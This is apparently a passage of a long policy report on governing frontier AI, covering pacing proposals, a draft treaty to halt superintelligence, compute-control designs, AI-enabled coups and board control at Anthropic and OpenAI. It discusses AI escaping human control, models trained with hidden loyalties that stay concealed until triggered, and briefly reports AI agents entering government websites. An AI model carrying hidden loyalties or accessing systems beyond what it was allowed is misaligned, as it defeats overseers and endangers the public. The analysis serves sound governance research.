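An antitrust exemption would matter for the kind of promise the companies most need, a conditional one in which each slows down only if the others do. But Congress could get the same result by writing the limit into law, without letting the companies bargain over it. Companies that obey the same law are not forming a cartel. They would lobby over the law, but legislators could change it without their consent. With an exemption, the companies would set the limit themselves, decide who took part and perhaps choose when to drop it. Amodei's second essay is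 mostly about legislation, so it is easier to defend on this point than his first.

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. One of them is Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. If the signatories agreed that Nvidia would sell only to developers who met the group's standards, a voluntary group would have something close to the power to halt AI development. Such an agreement would go far beyond the accord, but the possibility is a reason for officials to watch what the group discusses.

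### Who would gain power over whom

Amodei's legislation would let the government halt an unsafe model, although he describes pacing as different from halting. The government could block the model's commercial release, its training, or its use inside the company. Unlike the EU's recall power, this power would also cover models that a company never released. The agency in charge of the waiting period would have a lot of discretion too. If it lengthened the wait from 90 days to two years, self-improvement would nearly stop.

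Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" so that officials cannot make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. Anthropic has good reason to ask for this after the June export directive. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls, because nobody yet knows how to assess these risks reliably. He still prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own products. Amodei would also limit that control by leaving states free in most areas to pass stricter safety laws and letting courts continue to hold companies liable for harm they cause carelessly.

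If METR's evaluators were embedded in several competing companies, they might be the first outsiders to learn that one company had pulled far ahead, but they could not stop that company. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at an AI company can only complain, publish or leave. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can also end it, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending the company.

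Pacing might help the other companies gain on the leader. If AI sped up research tenfold, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old rate. If a common speed limit held everyone to three times the old rate, the same lead would equal nine months of progress. Anyone who fears that one company will overpower the rest therefore has a reason to support pacing, even though the leading company proposed it.

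The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, by contrast, wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and to concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. None of the three steps bans open weights, but parts of the plan would be hard for open-weight developers to follow. Anyone can use a model's published parameters to improve other models, so a developer could enforce a waiting period only by withholding the model until the period ended. Tests and resident evaluators would also be more expensive for small developers relative to their income. If the law covered only the most capable models, most small developers would avoid these costs until they caught up with the frontier.

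### Rules written by a few American firms

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few firms in one country would write the rules for everyone. The September accord supports his objection. An American president and representatives of six American companies signed it, promising to set standards among themselves. Companies elsewhere may have to meet those standards to sell AI in the United States. Cohere competes with these firms, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter, as they do.

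Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection about Amodei himself. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it down. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, Karpf doesn't think the industry can restrain its own excesses.

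Supporters of the plan can reply that only a few firms, all in one country, already decide how fast frontier AI develops. A law that let officials block those firms' models would reduce their power, even if the firms helped to draft it. The plan would achieve little without the firms that have the most dangerous models, because they most need to slow down. And if the limits apply only to those firms, companies like Cohere can catch up.

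This reply is a good answer to the charge that pacing is a trick to protect the leading companies, but a weaker one for people outside the United States. An American agency would answer to the American president, Congress and courts, while its mistakes could affect everyone. Canada and France would have no vote on how long the waiting period lasted or which capabilities counted as dangerous. Amodei's second step mentions other democracies, but in 2026 none of them had a formal role in the accord.

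*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. That would answer Gomez more completely than any national law. But an assembly without inspectors, courts or control of chips would have to persuade a government to enforce its decisions, and today that would probably be the American government.

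### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

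Unlike the White House accord, a court order would be binding, and the companies would not choose its terms but could appeal it openly. It could also stop work that no agency currently has clear power to stop. But a judge with no special knowledge of AI would be making a decision of worldwide importance under a law written for ordinary business disputes. An order would bind only the companies in the case, so developers in China could continue. The plaintiffs would also have to show that building the models is an unfair practice, which is harder than showing that it is dangerous.

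Whether or not the suit succeeds, if judges treat executives' warnings as evidence against their companies, lawyers will advise executives to stop warning people. The public and regulators have learned a good deal about what Amodei fears, for instance, from his essays.

### What binds anyone in early December

Most of the promises the companies made in the autumn are not legally binding. The firmest rules that apply to the companies come from earlier laws.

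| Measure | Who has accepted it or must follow it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI | Voluntary |
| Wait of 14 days | Anthropic, as an experiment | Voluntary |
| Controls and audits in the White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days and the other principles | Nobody yet | Would need a new law |
| State rules on transparency and incident reports | Frontier developers covered by state law | Binding |
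| EU power to restrict or recall a model | Companies that sell in the EU | Binding, with fines |

None of the binding rules limits how fast a company may improve its models. Companies still have some reason to keep their voluntary promises, since breaking one in public would be embarrassing and might lead competitors to break theirs. But Anthropic could end its 14-day wait simply by announcing that the experiment was over, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when a competitor was about to overtake it.

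### China's response

China has rejected American calls to slow down. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump showed little interest in going further. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked, arguing that the United States was leading.

Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips. He supports three bills that would tighten the chip restrictions. From Beijing's position, the offer has some of the same flaws as Baruch's in 1946, because China would accept limits and inspections while the United States kept its advantage. Amodei replies that, with the chip restrictions in place, the United States can slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" and give up little strategic advantage.

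It is doubtful that American companies would keep their lead if they waited 60 days, the longer of the two periods, before using a new model to build the next. Lifland's estimates imply that this wait would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the American frontier. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, they could catch up in that time. They might slow down too, because they have fewer chips and learn partly from American models, which would also improve more slowly. But nobody knows how much of the gap would remain, and Chinese companies have not promised to wait even 14 days.

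## A draft treaty that would halt superintelligence development

An agreement among American companies cannot slow Chinese laboratories, so researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would stop superintelligence development everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the treaty in fifteen articles with a commentary. The researchers accept that no government is ready to sign it, but they want a text to exist in case leaders become frightened enough to seek one.

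The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. In the meantime, people could keep using existing AI models.

### Why MIRI prefers a halt

Two of the drafters, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, had compared the alternatives in May 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development, and later use them.
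- In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development worldwide.
- In "Light-Touch", companies carry on with little government involvement, much as they do now.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", states hold each other back as under MAIM.

Barnett and Scher rate how much of each major risk the four scenarios carry.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
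|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer the halt mainly because of the first column. They think superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default, and that only a halt could give researchers decades to prevent this. They also doubt that the Light-Touch world can last. They expect companies to release open models that help people make biological weapons, which are much easier to use than to defend against, and governments to step in once AI matters enough to their armies.

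The ratings are judgements, and the most doubtful is the low rating for risk of war under a halt. That rating assumes that nearly every country joins or gives in, yet the treaty that Barnett and Scher later helped to draft allows air strikes on countries that do neither. The halt rates no better than Light-Touch on lock-in.

The off switch is easier to argue for than the halt, because a government that doubts AI will cause extinction might still want to be able to stop a project that helps terrorists. But somebody would have to control the off switch, as with Critch's network of pulse emitters.

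### What countries would give up

The draft treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs advance approval |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |
| Over 10^23, to retrain a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took about three times that limit, so the treaty would have prohibited its training. DeepSeek could have done a run a tenth the size, but only after American and Chinese inspectors had visited the data centre, checked that the code used only methods on an approved list, and each given written approval.

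Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and move it to a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so hobbyists are unlikely to break the rules by accident. The deadline looks too optimistic, since the appendix allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

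Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Running a finished model requires much less communication between chips than training a new one, so linking chips with slow cables could prevent training while still letting owners run existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

The treaty would restrict research too. A technical body would ban some work on better training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips, and would monitor the rest. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned work. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think it is unavoidable, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on training ineffective. The treaty would still allow research on specific applications such as medical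 diagnosis.

### What could happen to countries outside

The halt has to cover every country to work. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. The gap between American and Chinese companies has since shrunk to about three months.

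Members generally could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, including the kinds used in phones. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member that attacked would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger was over. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

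Under the draft's definitions, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. So a country outside the treaty that trained an ordinary chatbot with 2 × 10^24 operations could in principle face an attack. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would first decide whether it met those conditions, and the treaty's council would review that decision afterwards.

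### What inspectors could and could not find

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, along with transmission lines that satellites can see. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters of under 100 to be very difficult to find.

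Clusters of about 1,000 chips are therefore a serious gap. Under the drafters' assumptions about efficiency, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in 12 days and repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in five weeks. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than three years, so a cheat who wanted a frontier model quickly would need a larger cluster, which would be easier to find.

The United States has already lost track of many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The Chinese government may know where most of these chips are and could declare them, but the United States would have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

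A country could demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site and get access within 24 hours. However, the draft requires the American and Chinese members of the council to agree to each inspection, so either government could block one on its own soil. Blocking an inspection would strongly suggest that something was wrong, and each government could still learn about violations from its spies or from whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. Military data centres are another weak point, because the draft gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, and a government's secret project would probably be at such a site.

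Research is the hardest thing to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for American and Chinese officials to interview many of them and track where they work. But a handful of people could work on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that spies might miss them.

Better equipment would help inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust to check the results. Inspectors would still have to rely on the first count of chips, on each other's honesty and on the monitoring devices themselves, as Friedman's *AI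 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out about a similar plan.

### Whether the halt could last

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^25 operations today. If algorithms kept improving and nobody lowered the limits, the treaty would eventually stop catching it.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Falls below the ban at 10^24 after | Needs no approval after |
|---|---|---|
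| Ninefold | 1 year | 3 years |
| Threefold | 2 years | 6 years |
| 1.3-fold | 9 years | 26 years |

The threefold row uses the historical rate, and the ninefold row uses twice that pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic. The 1.3-fold row is a guess at what a fairly successful research ban might achieve. A halt of several decades therefore depends much more on the research ban than on the limits on training runs, but the research ban is the hardest for inspectors to check.

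The technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but it would then have to watch smaller groups of chips. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the limit for unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. After that, inspectors would need to monitor powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single discovery could also use up years of the margin at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

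The draft allows people to run existing models freely because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If METR is right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, that is no longer true, and inspectors would have to check what models were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. They could do this in registered data centres, though it would greatly reduce privacy, but not for open-weight models running on a few unregistered chips. Models running on so few chips would do research slowly, however.

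Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited. The number of chips is growing too. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter doubles about every nine months.

### Plan A and a deadline for the halt

The AI Futures Project thinks governments should slow AI development but expects any long halt to collapse. Its *AI 2040* tells the story of its preferred policy, "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group published it in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

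Both governments would take joint control of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies would continue to train models there, up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, development would pause with AI about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of copies of this AI would then work on alignment in guarded data centres, monitored by people and other AI systems.

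*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, gives three reasons why the deal has a deadline. Arms control agreements break down, as the New START treaty between the United States and Russia did before it expired in 2026. A secret project could catch up using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Cheaper training would eventually let a university laboratory build dangerous AI.

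Plan A mostly avoids the need for a research ban, but it has other risks. It relies on people controlling billions of expert AI systems before anyone has solved alignment. It also makes research public so that both governments can see what companies are doing, and a secret project could use the published ideas. Friedman reports that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on inspecting data centres and monitoring them at scale has not started or is behind schedule.

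The scenario has no formal procedure for disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job, and American regulators want a ban. The US president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. If bargaining fails, each government can destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the scenario's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even this arrangement would be better than the present one.

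The critic doubts that China would sign. The AI Futures Project expects China to want an enforced tie because it is losing the race, but Chinese leaders may not think they are losing, since China leads in batteries, robots and many other industries. The scenario's author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

### Letting a minority of states stop development

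A less detailed proposal from 2026 would spread the power to halt development among more actors. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few remote facilities and supervise AI development there. The organization would begin with a strong executive, which member states would appoint and could overrule on major decisions. The proposal builds on *Taking control* (2023), which proposed a single international AI laboratory and an emergency system that would let world leaders quickly stop AI development.

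The newer proposal would also give member states a remote off switch that a large minority, perhaps 30%, could use to stop a project even if the organisation objected. Countries with suitable weapons could bomb the facilities as a last resort.

Here are the three designs side by side:

| Design | Who decides | Who can block | Who can restart development |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, by consensus | Either of them | Both together |
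| Plan A | The United States and China, by bargaining | Either, at the risk of losing its own chips | Both, by raising the ceiling |
| Organisation controlling compute | An executive that member states appoint | About 30% of members | Probably the executive, once too few members object |

The 30% rule would make it much harder for two powerful governments to run AI development for their own benefit. It would also let 15 countries demand money or concessions in return for not using the switch. A hacker who gained control of the switch could shut down most of the world's AI. The United States and China have the least reason to accept the rule, because each would lose the veto it has under the other designs, and neither can be forced to join.

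### A monopoly held by two governments

The main objection to MIRI's draft is that its Executive Council would itself concentrate global control. At first the council would have only two members, who together could stop almost anyone on Earth from building advanced AI.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence first, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply is strong as long as the council only stops development, because a captured council would then have great power over one industry but no superintelligence to extend that power beyond it.

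That condition might not last. The technical body could exempt from the limits any activities it considered safe, and only the United States and China could veto an exemption. The council would appoint the body's head and could dismiss them. The two governments could therefore approve a large joint project while everyone else remained under the ban. Pimpale thinks a treaty of this kind could confer a decisive strategic advantage.

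The treaty limits the council's mandate to AI, chips and related research, but the council's two members could change that mandate by agreeing between themselves to amend the treaty. Other countries could only make recommendations, so they might later be bound by much stricter terms than those they ratified. The head of the technical body could also tighten limits or widen the research restrictions for 30 days without anyone else's approval.

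The shared veto is a better protection, but mainly for the United States and China, which hold it. Each can stop the other from using the council against it, but the veto doesn't protect a country like Brazil if the two agree. Either government could also keep the halt in place forever by refusing to accept that AI had become safe. The draft suggests conditions for restarting development, such as years of success in alignment research, but leaves the details open.

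The draft allows the council to expand. Each new veto would make abuse harder, but it would also make it harder to approve an inspection or end the halt. Powerful states may also reserve the seats for themselves. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a proposal from the research group Forethought, gives founding roles to the Five Eyes intelligence allies and to countries that are essential for making chips. It admits that this is "unjust to most of the world's population" but says it may be the only feasible way to avoid control by a single nation.

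The right to withdraw offers little protection. A country must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable all its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it leaves. It can still face attack afterwards. These conditions are reasonable, because without them a country could join, buy chips and leave to build superintelligence. But a small country could escape the council's authority only by giving up most advanced AI, while nobody could easily make the United States or China, the governments that most need restraining, surrender their chips before leaving.

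Inspections could also turn into surveillance. The critic of Plan A pointed out that the plan would give governments physical access to most AI use, at a time when businesses, politicians and ordinary people might rely on AI for nearly everything. The plan reserves some computing for private use, but has no mechanism to make either government respect that. Its author replied that the plan could work with a much larger private share and that the alternatives would be worse for privacy. One commenter objected that the governments in charge could always choose the same plan without the safeguards.

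### Official steps by December 2026

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller measures, such as hotlines, joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and China have taken a few such steps. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, and the incident channel followed in September 2026, but neither agreement limits how anyone trains a model.

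Governments could develop verification technology without first agreeing on a halt. The American think tank IFP recommends that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, help lead a consortium that would develop the technology and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead in AI, so support for verification does not imply support for MIRI's treaty.

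## A small group seizing power through the leading AI project

If a company, government or treaty council could halt everyone else's AI development, a few people within it might take that power for themselves. They might also use the leading AI project to take over the government of the country where it is based. The fullest argument that AI would make such a coup easier is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They think a single person might be able to carry one out, even in an established democracy.

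The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control both robots and computers. Current systems fall short of that, although they are already very good at finding software flaws.

### Why coups have needed many people

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, if their leaders could keep the rest of the army from intervening. But even a few battalions include many people, any of whom can refuse or warn the government. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

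Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of them, that chance rises to about 60%. These numbers are invented, and real soldiers' decisions depend on what others do, which is why people who stage coups try to look certain to win. Still, replacing people with AI reduces the number who might stop the plot.

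Solving alignment would not prevent a small group from seizing power, since AI that reliably does what its controllers want is more useful for a coup. In the post *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare this danger with a takeover by AI itself. In both cases superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. They consider the two about equally important, but think people have neglected coups much more. A group could also stage a coup with AI that only appeared to be aligned, then lose power to it.

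### Systems loyal to one leader

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is AI that openly puts one leader's orders above everything else. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because many people will want AI in the army and the government to obey the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has legitimate authority, and can reasonably ask that military AI follow orders from the top. If its developers train it to obey both the head of state and the law without deciding which comes first, it might carry out an illegal order. In a war, officials might be too rushed to decide.

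It is also hard to specify when an AI should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and an AI may lack the facts to judge. Human soldiers have the same difficulty, but among thousands of them some would refuse, whereas thousands of copies of one AI system would probably all do the same thing.

AI would replace civil servants who can now delay an order, refuse it or tell the press. Governments also have legal powers they seldom use fully because they lack the staff. A leader with cheap, obedient AI could use those powers selectively against opponents.

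### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve its users and follow the law while secretly serving someone else. Researchers have already built simple models whose aims stay hidden until a chosen moment. For now, anyone doing this to a prominent model would have to do a lot of skilled work, and their colleagues would probably notice.

Forethought expects that protection to weaken as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people will see how a company makes its models. It considers senior executives the most likely culprits, since they have the most power over that process. A hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation of models to the next, so an army that carefully tested a system before buying it might be looking for a problem that began years earlier in a previous model.

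Nobody knows whether hiding a loyalty in an AI will be easier than finding one. Auditors will get better tools too, but they would be at a disadvantage if their own AI were much weaker than the developer's, which is why Cotra worries about a world in which one company is far ahead.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group with sole access to the best AI systems could seize power even if the army and government used no AI. The systems could give the group better weapons, hacking, propaganda and political advice than any of its opponents had.

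Forethought expects fewer projects to remain at the frontier because training is becoming more expensive, a company that automates its research may pull ahead, and a government might merge the companies into one national project. Inside each project, the strongest models may also be available to fewer people. Hundreds of researchers now need them for their work, but once AI does the research, the company could limit access to a few executives or officials.

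Safety measures can make it easier for a small group to seize power. A company has good reason to keep a model with dangerous hacking skills away from the public and most of its staff. But its chief executive may demand unrestricted access, perhaps arguing that monitoring slows the work, and employees would find it hard to refuse. A head of state could demand the same on grounds of national security. When fewer people use such a model, fewer can notice how capable it has become or what its users are asking it to do.

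### From one country to the world

Most of the Forethought report is about seizing power in a single country. Davidson and colleagues add in their post that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in AI.

Such a coup would give the group the powers of a state as well as control of the leading project. The new rulers could order domestic competitors to stop, or take their chips, and no court or legislature could stop them. If the coup happened in the United States, that alone would give them control of most of the world's frontier AI development. They could use the same means against foreign developers as a national project could, from chip controls to sabotage.

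A group that seized power in the United States could easily fail to extend its control to the rest of the world. The American lead over China is so short that a coup could erase it by disrupting the leading project for three months. If the project still needed researchers, they might leave or refuse to work. Taiwan could refuse to sell chips to a government it no longer trusted. China would still have nuclear weapons, and it would have more reason to sabotage American data centres if the people in charge had just shown they would break any rule.

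The rest of the world would also start with far more resources. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes the possibility that building AGI changes little, because AI progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and real-world effects come slowly. In that case, a coup would be a disaster for one country but wouldn't give anyone control over the others. An intelligence explosion could overcome many of these obstacles, so extending control from one country to the others depends mostly on whether an explosion happens and how large a lead it creates.

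### Which routes seem most likely

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) in Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future if superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both would put the overall risk from this scenario at about 12%.

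Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. The first route requires no coup, because the ruler already has power at home and gains it abroad.

Routes involving a company leader add up to about 8%. This figure apparently leaves out alliances with a head of government, because nonplus's main explanation for it is that a company has to get past its own government. The government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government doesn't face that obstacle, because he or she already directs the army, police and intelligence agencies and can present each new power over AI as a matter of national security.

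Researchers disagree about this ranking. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, says in *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that some worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others mostly about a head of state. Others worry less about deliberate seizures than about economic forces that would enrich a few people whether or not they wanted power.

To get these numbers, nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Models like this can be very sensitive to their inputs. For example, a route with four steps has about a 6% chance overall if each step has a 50% chance, and about a 13% chance if each step has a 60% chance. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages, since it follows from who controls armies and police now.

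### Who could stop Anthropic's leaders

The head of an AI company also has to get past the company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (October 2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, disclosed that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of its directors. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

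| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The founders, through their special share |
| 3 | The trust |
| 1 | The trust, but a board committee can refer its choice to the employees |

The last row comes from *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat and let employees decide by vote. So in a serious dispute, the trust and the founders might have three directors each, and the staff would choose the seventh. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and its chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put her there. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

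A vacant board seat can also affect who controls a company. In early October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so its directors could not outvote the other three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive would break a tie under the company charter then in force.

If the trust thought Dario Amodei was abusing his position, it could appoint directors willing to dismiss him. It could not stop a project directly, because it has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trustees also may not have the expertise to recognise a technical problem. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist, and experts in global health and national security. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

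Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment for a particular model is adequate and whether to go ahead. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes one exception, in which the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. It applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is already creating the same risks. Sharma wants companies to state who can pause a release and who can overrule the pause, and to work out beforehand whether they could afford a 90-day delay.

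The founders' share gives its holders a lot of power, but no founder can use it alone. If a majority of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same way as the public's. While all seven remain, the chief executive needs the support of three others, but if only three were left, two could control the share. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

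Outside shareholders can do very little. Anthropic warns them that they generally cannot affect the result of any vote. They could sue to enforce the trust agreement, but only if they had held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. In a company worth around $1.5 trillion, such a stake would probably cost about $100 billion.

Anthropic's arrangements are therefore strongest against investors who want the company to put profit first, and against one founder who breaks with the rest. They would do little if the founders and trustees agreed with each other, or if an executive hid what a model was doing from the board. They could not stop a government from taking over the company.

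### OpenAI's board, before and after 2023

OpenAI's experience shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a company's leader may not be enough to keep him out. On 17 November 2023 its directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the board, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous project.

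Altman won partly because OpenAI could do little without its staff. If AI systems had done most of the company's work, the staff's threat to resign would have mattered much less. Whoever controlled those systems, the board or the chief executive, might then have won.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission along with profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. California's attorney general, who could have objected to the change, obtained an agreement that gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit power to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's management leave decisions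 about halting a release to the board.

The committee has clear authority over releases, but someone who wanted to seize power might prefer not to release the model. The chief executive or a substitute also makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, worries that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who argued against both Bostrom and Yudkowsky on AI takeovers, joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

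### What governments could stop

A government has far more power over an AI company than any trust does. Police can arrest its executives, courts can freeze its money, and officials can cut off electricity to its data centres. The export directive of June 2026 showed that a company may comply quickly. If a company openly tried to build an army or defy the courts, its government could probably stop it.

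It is less clear that officials would notice a quieter attempt. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that under the White House accord of September 2026 no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. He adds that OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Officials who rely on companies for information might learn of a threat too late to use their powers.

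These powers also make the government more dangerous. A president who can switch off a company's models can threaten to do so unless the company grants access to them or changes what the models refuse to do. Congress and the courts could object, but they rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions, and AI might replace those people. If the head of government and the head of the leading company worked together, neither would check the other. That alliance is one of nonplus's two largest routes.

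### Rules, audits and shared access

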